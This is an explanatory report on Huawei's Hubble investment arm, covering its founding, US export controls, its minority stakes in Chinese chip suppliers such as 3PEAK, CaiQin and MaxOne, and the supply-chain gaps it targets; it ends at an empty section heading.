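# Huawei's Hubble Investment and its stakes in China's chip supply chain

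## What is Hubble, and why did Huawei create it?

Hubble is the investment arm of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and AI processors. Some English-language reports call it "Habo", the Chinese form of the name. It buys small stakes in Chinese companies, most of which make products used in chips or chipmaking, such as materials, machines and design software. Huawei founded Hubble in April 2019. The United States put Huawei on its export blacklist a month later, so the founding cannot simply have been a result of the blacklisting, although many accounts treat it as one.

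### Huawei and the suppliers behind a chip

Ren Zhengfei founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987 as a small reseller of imported telephone switches. In a report for the US Congress, *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies*, Gallagher (2022) put its 2020 revenue at $138 billion and described it as probably the largest of the world's four major makers of network equipment. Huawei's 2025 annual report, *2025 年年度报告*, gives a workforce of 213,000. The company's Ascend AI processors are now a large part of its plans. In September 2026 its rotating chairman David Wang announced two more AI chips for 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

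The chips come from HiSilicon, a subsidiary that Huawei set up in 2004. According to a January 2021 Nikkei Asia article, republished by KrASIA, HiSilicon had been China's biggest chip developer. It designed the Kirin processors in Huawei's better phones, processors for servers and base stations, and more surveillance-camera chips than any other company in the world. HiSilicon only designed its chips, so it relied on other companies to make them, and those companies had their own suppliers.

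The dependence starts with design software. Engineers lay out and check a chip's circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, and *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Hmaidi, 2024) names Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics as the three Western firms that dominate it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, made HiSilicon's best chips. Chip factories need silicon wafers, very pure gases and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for printing the circuit. Power and radio chips often use silicon carbide instead of silicon, and the lasers and detectors in fast optical links use indium phosphide.

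A lithography machine prints the circuit onto the wafer with ultraviolet light. Only three companies make these machines, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet kind that the most advanced chips require. A probe card then touches the finished wafer and checks each chip, so that the factory can throw out the bad ones before packaging. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it in the package.

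A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that one government's rules can cut a buyer off. ASML's machines are the best-known example. EDA software is another, and several less well-known materials and parts come close.

### How the United States cut Huawei off

The US restricted Huawei's access to US-controlled goods in three stages. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, to the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive such goods without a licence. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a rule from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, applied the licence requirement to every item under US export rules, with a "presumption of denial" for applications. The bureau added 46 more affiliates in a second rule that August.

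This left a large gap, because a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan to a HiSilicon design was generally not subject to US export controls, even though HiSilicon had designed it with American software and TSMC had made it on American machines. Huawei could therefore keep ordering its own chips. In May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce complained of this in a press release, *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, and announced a change to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The controls would now cover designs that Huawei or a listed affiliate produced with certain US software, as well as chips that foreign factories made to those designs on certain US equipment. Factories could finish work already under way if they shipped it within 120 days.

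Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until 17 August 2020, when the U.S. Department of Commerce issued a new rule. The rule covered items made with controlled US technology "whether or not specifically designed by or for Huawei", according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* (2020). The department's announcement, *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates.

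HiSilicon's phone business collapsed. Its shipments of smartphone processors fell 88% year on year in the first quarter of 2021, while the world market grew by 21%, according to the research firm Strategy Analytics. The embargo was never total. Gallagher records that the Commerce Department approved licences for at least $61 billion of exports to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021. But Huawei lost the means of making its own advanced chips, which a portfolio of Chinese chip suppliers might one day restore.

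### A response to what?

For most of its history, Huawei did not want an investment arm like Hubble. Ren had a rule against investing in companies that Huawei bought from or might buy from, because a buyer with no stake in any supplier is free to pick the best one. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, argues that the rule worked well as long as Huawei could buy from anywhere in the world, and that under it Huawei gave Chinese suppliers no special treatment.

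Huawei bought two foreign technology companies outright before 2019, a Belgian photonics company in 2013 and the British chip designer Neul in 2014, according to a Reuters report on the site TelecomLead. Some accounts therefore exaggerate when they say Huawei had a principle of never investing in any company. One is IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei investment subsidiary buys 40 companies in 3 years*, an English summary of a 2021 report by the Chinese financial magazine Caijing. Huawei began taking minority stakes in domestic suppliers in 2019.

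Huawei founded Hubble on 23 April 2019, according to the research company EqualOcean, 23 days before the Entity List rule took effect. Hubble therefore cannot have been a response to the listing, or to the 2020 rules that cut HiSilicon off from the factory that made its chips. Sanctions are nevertheless the usual explanation. Gao and Li, in *Huawei's Hubble shifts gears* (2025), wrote that Huawei launched Hubble "in response to US sanctions", and TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Invests in 60+ Chinese Chip Firms* (2025) places the founding after the United States had restricted Huawei's access to American technology.

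Huawei's earlier setbacks in the United States are unlikely to have been the motive for creating Hubble. Congress barred Huawei equipment from certain Defense Department networks in December 2017 and extended the ban to federal agencies generally in 2018. In January 2018, a deal to sell Huawei phones through the American carrier AT&T fell through, according to the South China Morning Post. These setbacks hurt Huawei's US sales, which a stake in a Chinese maker of silicon carbide does nothing to help.

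The criminal case is a better one. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and Ren's daughter, at the request of the United States on 1 December 2018 (China Daily's *Timeline* (2020) gives the date). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the January 2019 indictment alleged that Huawei had defrauded banks to do business with Iran.

Huawei had just seen an Iran case lead to the shutdown of ZTE, its smaller Chinese rival. In 2017 ZTE settled allegations similar to those against Huawei by agreeing to pay $1.2 billion, with a seven-year ban on American exports to the company suspended. The United States imposed the ban in 2018, and ZTE lost its American parts and suspended operations. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), ZTE regained access to the parts only after it agreed to pay more than $1 billion and the highest level of the US government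 intervened. Huawei faced similar charges from January 2019, and the Commerce Department cited the indictment as grounds for listing the company that May.

So the most plausible motive for founding Hubble when Huawei did is a precaution against ZTE's fate, though this is still an inference. *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reaches the same view, saying Huawei set Hubble up "apparently in anticipation of US actions". The nearest thing to an official explanation came in September 2020, when Guo Ping, then rotating chairman, spoke of American "suppression" and said, "we use investment and technology to help our supply chain partners become mature". That explains what Hubble was doing by 2020 but doesn't establish what Huawei had in mind in April 2019.

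Creating Hubble as a precaution would have been consistent with Huawei's policy of developing "spare tyres", in-house substitutes for foreign technology. RUSI traces that policy back to the early 2000s, with HiSilicon as the leading case. But Huawei had no substitutes for the factories, machines and software behind HiSilicon's designs. Yu Chengdong, the head of Huawei's consumer business, later admitted that it had been a mistake to go into chip design but not manufacturing.

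The sanctions explanation does fit Hubble's growth. Huawei founded Hubble before the listing but put substantial money into it afterwards. Reuters' count of its deals starts in August 2019, three months after the listing. Nikkei found 25 investments by January 2021, of which 18 dated from 2020, and ten of those 18 came after the August 2020 rule.

### Owners, money and decisions

"Hubble" refers to two legal entities, both controlled by Huawei's holding company, Huawei Investment & Holding. The first, Hubble Technology Investment Co., was founded in 2019 and is wholly owned by Huawei. By January 2022 it had become Hubble Technology Venture Capital Co., the name under which it registered as a private fund manager, according to Caixin's *Huawei Investment Arm Registers as Private Fund Manager* (2022). The second, the Shenzhen Hubble Investment Partnership, is a limited partnership formed in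 April 2021. Either entity can appear as the shareholder in a company Hubble invests in. For example, the partnership bought a stake in Qiangyi Semiconductor, a probe card maker in Suzhou, in June 2021.

The Hubble company founded in 2019 started with 700 million yuan in capital. Huawei doubled that to 1.4 billion in January 2020 and raised it to 2.7 billion (about $400 million) in October 2020, two months after the last of the American rules. In January 2021, Nikkei also put the company's paid-in capital at 2.7 billion. This is little money for a chip industry and very little for Huawei. Interconnected compares it with the 171 billion yuan in cash and equivalents that Huawei held at the end of 2019, of which it is less than 2%. The 2.7 billion figure predates the Shenzhen partnership and excludes any money Huawei has invested through it.

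Caijing's 2021 reporting is the best evidence on who picks Hubble's investments, and it suggests that other parts of Huawei do. Bai Yi, then Hubble's chairman and general manager, was also president of Huawei's Global Financial Risk Control Center and had been a vice president in Huawei's strategy department. A Huawei employee told Caijing that Hubble had "only a few dozen people", some of whom belonged administratively to the strategy department. The employee also said that, for a long time, the Huawei business department working in the investee's field had decided whether to invest. An investor who had looked at deals alongside Hubble said Huawei's vice president for procurement often joined the negotiations in person.

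Both informants were anonymous, and their account describes practice only up to 2021, but it fits the portfolio, which includes makers of laser sources, probe cards and design software. An ordinary venture fund with a few dozen staff would struggle to judge all of these. Huawei's engineers and buyers already knew which parts they could no longer get, and often which Chinese company came closest to making them. When Hubble takes a stake in a company, Huawei also tends to place orders with it, which is another reason to involve the buyers.

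One of Nikkei's sources said in January 2021 that local government officials were also helping Huawei look for companies to invest in. This is not evidence that the state chose the targets.

### How many companies?

Published counts of Hubble's portfolio range from 17 to over 100, but they do not all measure the same thing. The latest count, from DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Hubble builds AI optics supply chain through minority stakes* (2026), covers only one field.

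| Date | Count | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 17 | Deals closed since August 2019 | TelecomLead |
| January 2021 | 25, of which 20 in chips | Companies backed since the founding | KrASIA |
| June 2021 | 37, of which 34 in chips | Companies in the portfolio | IEEE ComSoc |
| All of 2021 | 28 | Chip-related companies that received investment that year | Hmaidi |
| Mid-2025 | Over 60 | Chip companies ever backed | TrendForce |
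| Mid-2025 | Over 50 | Companies in which Hubble still held shares | TrendForce |
| June 2025 | Over 100 | All companies ever backed | Gao and Li |
| November 2026 | 22 | Optics companies only | DIGITIMES |

The 2025 figures differ mostly because some count every company Hubble has ever backed, while others count only those whose shares it still holds. It is harder to tell how many it has sold out of, because the two press summaries of Nikkei's work don't make clear whether the "over 50" covers every kind of company or only chip companies. If it covers every kind, Hubble may have sold out of nearly half of the 100-odd companies it once backed; if only chip companies, about ten. The figures also come from different Chinese business databases: the 60 from Itjuzi, the 50 from Tianyancha and the January 2021 figure from Qichacha. A search under one of Hubble's two legal names will miss stakes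 held under the other.

The definition of a chip company is also loose. Taken at face value, the 2021 figures show Hubble's holdings outside chips falling from five to three during the months when it was buying fastest. Hubble may have sold a couple, but more likely the later count used a broader definition of "semiconductor-related".

Allowing for that imprecision, the chip counts are fairly consistent. Hubble had backed 20 chip companies as of January 2021 and made 28 chip investments that year, for a total of 48 companies if none of the 28 was a follow-on investment. By mid-2025 the total was just over 60, so Hubble seems to have made most of its chip investments in its first three years.

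## What does a small stake do for Huawei and for the supplier?

Hubble mostly buys about 10% of a company or less. In January 2021 its stakes ranged from 3% to 15%, according to KrASIA, with the largest in NineCube, a chip-design software (EDA) company in Wuhan. KrASIA's *Huawei's web of chipmaking firms scales up independent supply chains*, a Nikkei article from late 2025, lists stakes of 2% in HHCK, which makes packaging materials for chips, and 4% in Vertilite, which makes semiconductors for optical communications. A shareholder of this size can't choose the management or order the company to sell to Huawei. Huawei's influence comes mainly from being a very large customer.

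### From a gap to an order

A deal usually starts with a part that Huawei can no longer buy abroad or fears losing access to. Huawei's purchasing managers often join the talks, so the supplier's founders negotiate with an investor and a possible customer at the same time.

When a supplier issues new shares to Hubble, the money goes into the business and can pay for engineers or machines. When Hubble buys shares from an existing shareholder, the money goes to that shareholder instead.

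Huawei still has to test the product. If satisfied, it certifies the company as a qualified supplier. 3PEAK, a chip designer in Suzhou, began working with Huawei in 2016 and qualified in 2017, according to IEEE ComSoc. Two securities analysts, 潘 and 陈 (2021), reported in *十年磨一剑,再攀新高峰* that 3PEAK's base-station chips had passed the tests of a leading Chinese telecom equipment maker, which they did not name, and had replaced some imported parts.

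After investing, Huawei places orders with the supplier. If the product doesn't exist yet, Huawei may promise to use it once the company can make it. IEEE ComSoc's summary of the Caijing report calls this a strong driving force for the Chinese chip industry. A new supplier's biggest problem is often finding its first customer. A faulty chip can cost the buyer far more than it saved on the price, so a buyer that can get the established foreign part has little reason to take the risk. Without customers, the supplier never learns how its product fails in real use. Huawei has more reason to be that first customer because sanctions have taken away many of its safer choices.

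The supplier improves by correcting its product until Huawei accepts it. Kevin Xu of Interconnected, whom IEEE ComSoc quotes, said "there's no better training than serving a real (and big) customer."

Not every deal follows this sequence. 3PEAK had already been a qualified supplier for about two years when Hubble bought its shares.

### Three investments

3PEAK designs analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage, and competes with the American company Analog Devices. Press accounts differ on the size and date of Hubble's investment. KrASIA reported that Hubble bought 6% four months before 3PEAK listed in September 2020 on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. Thierry Heles, of the trade publication Global Corporate Venturing, wrote that Hubble paid $10.2 million for 8% in July 2019.

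Hubble's stake in 3PEAK (思瑞浦) was 8% before the company's listing and 6% afterwards, so both percentages are right. The listing prospectus, 思瑞浦's *招股说明书* (2020), shows that 3PEAK issued 20 million new shares, which raised the total from 60 million to 80 million. Hubble's 4.8 million shares therefore became a smaller percentage of the company.

The investment almost certainly dates from 2019. IEEE ComSoc also gives that year, and the prospectus describes the company's largest customer in 2019, "customer A", as a related party, which fits a 2019 investment if customer A is Huawei, as most accounts assume. Heles's article is not entirely consistent, because it gives a July date but also describes the investment as less than nine months old at the time of the listing. The second statement would rule out KrASIA's version only if the nine months were nearly up, and the July date is more specific.

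Hubble paid $10.2 million for 8% of the company, which valued the whole company at about $127.5 million. Heles gives a listing price of $16.93 a share, which made Hubble's 4.8 million shares worth about $81 million, eight times what it had paid.

Customer A, which the prospectus does not name, provided 57.13% of 3PEAK's revenue in 2019. *Huawei's Semiconductor Investee 3PEAK Starts Trading on Star Market* (Kan and Lu, 2020) identified Huawei as the biggest customer, with around 60% of revenue. 3PEAK's five largest customers together had provided only 45.74% of revenue in 2018, so Huawei's share must have risen by at least 11 percentage points in 2019, the year Hubble invested.

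CaiQin depended on Huawei even more. It makes ceramic filters for 5G base stations, which let the wanted radio frequencies through and block the rest. Huawei accounted for 91.34% of its revenue in 2019, according to IEEE ComSoc, and Hubble bought 4.58% of CaiQin the following year. Hubble bought existing shares, so its money went to the seller.

A Chinese article reposted on a defence forum under the heading *The story continue* gives the history behind that percentage. A forum post is a weak source, but its figures agree closely with IEEE ComSoc's. In 2017, Huawei bought about 20 million yuan of goods from CaiQin, roughly a sixth of CaiQin's revenue of 120 million yuan. In 2019, it bought 1.29 billion yuan of goods, and CaiQin's revenue reached 1.4 billion yuan.

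Hubble's Shenzhen partnership invested in the probe card maker Qiangyi Semiconductor, called MaxOne in English, in June 2021, as the company increased its registered capital. MaxOne listed in December 2025 on the STAR Market, where it is known as 强一股份. Its half-year filing shows that Hubble held 6,219,000 shares, or 4.80%, on 30 June 2026 (强一股份, 2026).

MaxOne listed at 85.09 yuan a share, which made Hubble's holding worth about 529 million yuan. In late August 2026, on the last trading day before MaxOne announced an employee share plan, the shares traded at an average of 463.77 yuan. At that price the holding was worth about 2.88 billion yuan, more than the 2.7 billion Huawei had put into the original Hubble company by January 2021.

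This gain was on paper, because all of Hubble's shares were still under a lock-up at the end of June and it could not sell them on the market. MaxOne has proposed giving shareholders four extra shares for every ten they hold. If the plan went ahead, Hubble would own about 8.7 million shares, but its stake would still be 4.80%.

### Do the shares or the orders matter more?

The orders mattered more to CaiQin than Hubble's stake did. CaiQin's revenue had already grown more than elevenfold before Hubble owned any shares, and the share transfer brought no new money into the business.

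The case of 3PEAK is less clear. Huawei was also ordering from 3PEAK before it invested, but its share of 3PEAK's revenue jumped in 2019, the year of the investment. The stake may have encouraged Huawei to buy more. But the United States also put Huawei on the Entity List that year, which gave Huawei a good reason to move orders to Chinese chip designers whether or not it owned part of them.

Empyrean Technology, a major Chinese EDA company, has had no investment from Huawei, but an anonymous source told Nikkei that it "is closely cooperating with Huawei on development and performance verification". If that is right, a supplier can get much of what Huawei offers, including its engineers' time and a demanding user for its product, without selling Hubble any shares. However, this is only one source, and EDA software is so important to Huawei that it may treat Empyrean better than it would treat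 a maker of a minor component.

These cases could understate how much Hubble's investment helps young companies. 3PEAK and CaiQin already had products that Huawei was buying. Most of Hubble's investees were at an early stage in 2021, according to IEEE ComSoc, and a company with no product to sell may need the money to survive until it has one. The best-documented companies are also the ones that did well enough to go public and publish accounts. An investee that failed would be much harder to find.

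Shares can also give Huawei things that orders don't, such as information. A customer sees the finished product and whatever the supplier chooses to show, while a director can see the accounts and the plans for new factories. Hubble had nominated a director at MaxOne, Jiang Dacai, who resigned on 20 April 2026 for personal reasons. Two other investors had also nominated directors, so the seat was not a special privilege for Huawei.

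Hubble's stake did not give Huawei control of MaxOne. The company's founder, Zhou Ming, held 20.95% directly and another 10.37% through three partnerships he controlled. His total stake was more than six times Hubble's.

An investment from Hubble may also reassure other investors. They can reasonably guess that Huawei's engineers have looked at the product and that Huawei might buy it, whereas they could infer less from an ordinary fund's investment. It is hard to say how much extra money this has brought to investees, since the companies Huawei picks would probably have attracted investors anyway.

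Huawei can also profit from the stake. When its orders make a supplier more valuable, Hubble's stake rises in value too, and Huawei recovers some of the cost of helping the supplier develop. The sums are large for Hubble but small for Huawei. Even the 2.88 billion yuan holding in MaxOne is less than 2% of the cash Huawei had at the end of 2019, so profit looks like a bonus rather than the reason for investing.

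Huawei's orders probably matter more than the stake, which makes the relationship somewhat closer. In exchange, Huawei gives up the freedom from supplier ties that Ren's old rule had protected, because a buyer that owns part of one supplier has a reason to favour it over a better one.

### Depending on one buyer

CaiQin's later accounts show how far sales can fall at a supplier that relies on Huawei. Its revenue was 370 million yuan in 2023, about a quarter of the 2019 figure. In 2019, Huawei alone had bought 1.29 billion yuan of goods from CaiQin. Even if Huawei was CaiQin's only customer in 2023, its purchases had fallen by more than 70%.

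Profit fell faster and sooner. The forum article gives a net profit of 720 million yuan for 2019. By 2021, the year after Hubble bought its stake, profit was 87 million. It fell to 77 million in 2022 and 47 million in 2023, and in June 2024 the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked the company to explain the decline. These figures appear in 灿勤科技's *关于2023年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2024), CaiQin's reply to the exchange. The 2023 drop came mainly from a 34 million yuan cut in government subsidies rather than from Huawei, but a cut of that size can't explain why CaiQin lost a billion yuan of revenue. Hubble's stake did not protect CaiQin from losing most of its orders.

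According to the forum article, CaiQin's revenue in 2017 was spread fairly evenly over filters, antennas, resonators and other components. By the first half of 2020 Huawei provided 92.68% of revenue, and sales of other products had shrunk so sharply that the filters Huawei bought were the only major product left. In the writer's view, CaiQin seemed to have abandoned the other products on purpose. Concentrating on filters was a sensible use of a small company's engineers while Huawei was buying, but it left CaiQin with little else to sell if Huawei stopped.

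IEEE ComSoc warns that some investees may have to give up other customers, partly because serving Huawei takes so much effort. But Hubble's stake evidently did not oblige 3PEAK to sell only to Huawei. According to Kan and Lu, 3PEAK also supplied ZTE and Samsung in 2020. Both companies compete with Huawei in network equipment.

3PEAK's revenue fell 39%, from 1.78 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.09 billion in 2023, and a profit of 267 million yuan turned into a loss of 35 million. In 2024 revenue recovered slightly, to 1.22 billion, but the loss grew to 197 million. These totals do not show how much Huawei was buying, so the decline could have come from smaller Huawei orders or from a general fall in demand for analog chips.

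思瑞浦 has recovered strongly. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was 1.53 billion yuan, up 80% on a year earlier and already more than in all of 2024 (思瑞浦, 2025). In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue was 702 million yuan, up 66.5%, and its profit was 105 million yuan (思瑞浦, *2026 年第一季度报告*, 2026). CaiQin's revenue, by contrast, grew only 7% in 2023 from a much reduced level.

### How US rules treat a minority stake

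A Hubble investment does not put a company under the Entity List's restrictions. The list names organisations and addresses, and its restrictions have historically not extended to companies those organisations own, as the law firm Fenwick explains. An American exporter can therefore sell to an investee that is not itself listed, subject to the ordinary export rules, but cannot use the investee as a front for supplying Huawei.

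In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which would change this for any company whose listed owners together hold 50% or more of it. Such a company faces the same licence requirements as those owners. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, two listed organisations with 25% each would bring a company under the rule, even if neither controlled it. The restricted company would then count as a listed owner of any company in which it held shares, so the rule could reach several layers of subsidiaries.

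The United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as a result of trade talks with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Even if the rule took effect, a typical Hubble stake would be far below the threshold. Other listed organisations would have to own at least another 45.2% of MaxOne to bring it under the rule. But a stake below the threshold could still cause trouble, because the rule treats significant minority ownership by a listed organisation as a "red flag" that requires an exporter to look more closely at where its goods might end up. An exporter that knows a listed organisation owns part of a customer would also have to find out how much, and would need a licence if it couldn't.

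Hubble made most of its chip investments years before the Affiliates Rule, when even a majority stake would not have triggered the Entity List's restrictions automatically, so the timing is not evidence that it kept its stakes small to avoid American restrictions. Huawei could have expected such a rule, since the US Treasury has long applied a similar one to its own sanctions, but that is speculation. Small stakes also have more ordinary advantages, since they are cheap and founders are more willing to sell them.

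An investee can face more legal risk from selling to Huawei than from having it as a shareholder. The August 2020 rule restricts sales to Huawei of goods made with controlled US technology, regardless of who owns the seller. Even a supplier in which Huawei holds no shares, such as Empyrean, has to consider that rule when it does business with Huawei.

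## Which supply gaps has Hubble invested in, and what have the companies achieved?

According to IEEE ComSoc's summary of Caijing's reporting, Hubble began with chip materials and optical chips in late 2019 and the first half of 2020, moved on to chip-design software (EDA) in late 2020 and early 2021, and turned to factory equipment in the months before July 2021.

### Why that order?

The order of Hubble's investments fits the American rules fairly well. HiSilicon could still send its designs to TSMC until the May 2020 rule. Hubble made its EDA deals within months of that rule and its main equipment deals the year after.

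But Hubble might have started with materials whatever Washington did, because China had better companies in that field, and an investor who wanted usable products soon would have backed them first. SICC, which makes silicon carbide wafers in Shandong, had been mass-producing small wafers since 2015, according to its *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. By contrast, China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, described China's capabilities in EDA and factory equipment as "very weak".

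The phases also overlapped, so Caijing's order is best read as a shift of emphasis. KrASIA's January 2021 article already names two equipment makers, Skyverse and Allsemi, among Hubble's investees. In December 2020, in the middle of the EDA deals, Hubble put 30 million yuan into Xinyao, which makes gallium arsenide and indium phosphide, for a 23.91% stake, according to a broker's note on the investment site Futu, *Yunnan Germanium Industry (002428) commentary on important matters*. A month later, KrASIA gave Hubble's largest stake as 15%, perhaps because the business database had not yet recorded the Xinyao deal. Pandaily's *Huawei Hubble Invests in Xianpu Gas Technology of Optical Fiber Chemical Industry* lists EDA, silicon carbide, photoresist and display chips among the fields Hubble invested in from the second half of 2021.

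### The gaps and the results

Huawei would benefit most from Chinese products that replace foreign ones in advanced chips, such as AI processors. Most of Hubble's investees are some way short of that. A company may have a working product but few customers, or sell samples to factories that still rely on a foreign supplier. Hubble's most successful investees have grown by selling very large volumes, but only for simpler chips.

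| Gap and purpose | Main foreign suppliers | Investees | Stake and date | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon carbide wafers, for power and radio chips | Wolfspeed, Coherent | SICC, TankeBlue, Epiworld, Tianyu | SICC and TankeBlue by January 2021 | Volume sales worldwide, but not for AI processors |
| Photoresist, for printing circuits | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Xuzhou B&C Chemical, Winscene | 300 million yuan in B&C, 2021; small stake in Winscene | B&C's better resists passed factory tests; sales just starting to grow |
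| Packaging compounds, for protecting finished chips | Sumitomo Bakelite, Resonac | HHCK | 2% as of late 2025 | Second-largest Chinese maker, buying the largest |
| EDA, for designing and checking chips | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | NineCube | 15%, December 2020 | Tools exist; use in advanced chips unproven |
| Lasers for lithography machines | Cymer, Gigaphoton | RSLaser | 4.76%, June 2021 | Lasers exist; volume use unproven |
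| Inspection and other factory machines | KLA, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Skyverse, Allsemi | By January 2021 | Machines exist; role in advanced chips unclear |
| Valves and pipes for process gases | Swagelok, Fujikin | Aerotech | Small stake as of late 2025 | Expanding its factory |
| Probe cards, for testing wafers | FormFactor, Technoprobe | MaxOne | Bought June 2021; 4.80% in June 2026 | Mass production; listed December 2025 |
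| Radio-frequency and analog parts, for base stations | Skyworks, Qorvo, Broadcom, Analog Devices | 3PEAK, CaiQin | 8% in 2019; 4.58% in 2020 | Volume sales to Huawei |

### Silicon carbide

Hubble's investees have achieved the most in silicon carbide. A substrate maker grows a silicon carbide crystal from a seed, slices it into wafers and polishes them. An epitaxy company then grows a thin layer of silicon carbide with carefully controlled properties on each wafer, and a chipmaker builds its power chips in that layer. Hubble has backed two substrate makers, SICC and TankeBlue, and two epitaxy companies, Epiworld and Tianyu.

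Foreign suppliers controlled most high-end substrates for years, Hu wrote for the financial news site Bamboo Works in August 2026. By 2023 SICC was one of the world's three largest substrate makers by revenue. In 2025 it had more than half of the 8-inch market and 27.5% of the 6-inch market, according to SICC's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The 8-inch market was still small, as 6-inch wafers made up over 90% of world shipments. But an 8-inch wafer yields about twice as many chips, and the big chipmakers are spending heavily on 8-inch production lines, so SICC's lead could become more valuable.

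The epitaxy companies are also large. Epiworld, in Xiamen, is backed by Hubble, according to Bamboo Works' *Wafer maker Epiworld file for Hong Kong listing*. It has been the world's largest silicon carbide epitaxy foundry by sales volume since 2023, with over 30% of the market in 2024, according to its *Application Proof*. This share probably leaves out chipmakers that grow the layer themselves. Tianyu Semiconductor, in Dongguan, had 38.8% of Chinese revenue from silicon carbide epitaxial wafers in 2023 and about 15% of the world total, according to its own *Application Proof*. All of these figures come from market researchers quoted in the companies' filings, but even a generous market definition couldn't make a minor supplier look this large.

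Prices then fell sharply. SICC raised its output from 410,200 wafers in 2024 to 690,400 in 2025, but its revenue from silicon carbide materials fell from 1.47 billion to 1.22 billion yuan. Dividing revenue by output gives about 3,590 yuan a wafer in 2024 and 1,770 in 2025. These are rough estimates, since SICC may not have sold every wafer in the year it made it, and the mix of sizes changed. Its gross margin dropped from 24.6% to 9.7%, and it went from a profit of 179 million yuan to a loss of 208 million.

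Lee reported in *Epiworld renew IPO pitch* that Epiworld's revenue fell 30% in the first five months of 2025 and that government subsidies equaled nearly 32% of revenue. Tianyu sold only 132,072 wafers in 2023 and had a backlog of unsold wafers as early as 2024. It still planned to raise its capacity to about 800,000 wafers a year, which Yicai Global interpreted as an attempt to offset lower prices with lower costs.

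The recovery in 2026 has been uneven:

- SICC's revenue for the first half rose 15.1% to 914 million yuan and its gross margin recovered to 22.9%, according to SICC's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). It still lost 59 million yuan, all of it in the first quarter. It made a profit of 1.9 million in the second.
- Epiworld's revenue rose 92% to 578 million yuan and it made a profit of 49 million, according to Epiworld's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026*.
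- Tianyu's revenue rose only 4.3%, to 348 million yuan, and its wafers and services cost slightly more to produce than they sold for. It lost 123 million, which Tianyu Semiconductor's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* attributes largely to falling wafer prices.

For TankeBlue, there is no comparable evidence.

The price war has hurt Hubble as a shareholder but should help Huawei, which buys power chips. Chinese silicon carbide has filled a gap at home and also sells abroad. Customers outside mainland China provided 47% of SICC's revenue from customers in 2025, and over half of the world's ten largest makers of power chips have bought from it. Foreign chipmakers can still buy American substrates, so they presumably chose SICC's for price or quality.

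None of this relieves the shortage of AI processors. Processors such as Huawei's Ascend are silicon chips, and more silicon carbide doesn't help a factory make more of them. Silicon carbide does make the power supplies in AI data centres more efficient, and Epiworld, which Hubble backed, credits much of its recent growth to that demand. But the demand doesn't come from Huawei in particular. Four of the world's five largest makers of silicon carbide power chips are Epiworld customers, and Epiworld says they belong to the supply chain for the AI data centres of Nvidia, Ascend's main competitor.

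SICC is also developing silicon carbide layers that could help cool AI chips by carrying heat away from them inside the package. The layers would not replace the silicon in the chips, and SICC still describes advanced packaging as an emerging field.

### Radio-frequency and analog parts

The radio-frequency and analog chip companies Hubble invested in reached volume sales early, mainly because Huawei was already buying from two of them, 3PEAK and CaiQin, when Hubble invested. These chips don't need the most advanced factories, which may also explain why companies of this kind were among the first to go public. Pandaily's *A Look at Seven Listed Semiconductor Firms in China Backed by Huawei* lists 3PEAK, CaiQin and SICC, along with makers of small memory chips, power chips and lasers. None of the seven makes EDA software or chipmaking machines.

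### Photoresist

Factories need different photoresists for different wavelengths of light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. KrF resists work at 248 nanometres, ArF resists at 193, and the most advanced resists, for extreme-ultraviolet light, at 13.5. Factories test a new resist for a long time before using it because a small impurity can ruin a whole batch of wafers.

Hubble invested 300 million yuan in Xuzhou B&C Chemical in 2021, according to Chinese financial reporting that TrendForce (2026) cites. This was a large investment by Hubble's standards, equal to about a ninth of the 2.7 billion yuan Huawei had paid into the original Hubble company by January 2021. B&C's chairman, Fu Zhiwei, said its better KrF and ArF resists had passed verification at leading chip factories and were beginning to sell in larger amounts.

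Fu didn't name the factories, and as chairman he has good reason to sound optimistic. Even if he is right, China has a long way to go, because its share of KrF and ArF resists is still below 1%. B&C hopes to mass-produce several important resist materials for advanced chips within five years, or by around 2031.

Chinese extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) resists are still in development. Chinese factories can't buy the machines that would use them, so they make their most advanced chips with 193-nanometre light. For now, a good resist for that light, called an ArF resist, would be more useful to Huawei than an EUV one.

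Shanghai Winscene, another photoresist maker in which Huawei has a small stake, was building a factory in Shanghai in late 2025, according to KrASIA. The construction suggests that Winscene expects customers, but it is little evidence of the photoresist's quality.

### Packaging compounds and carbon wafers

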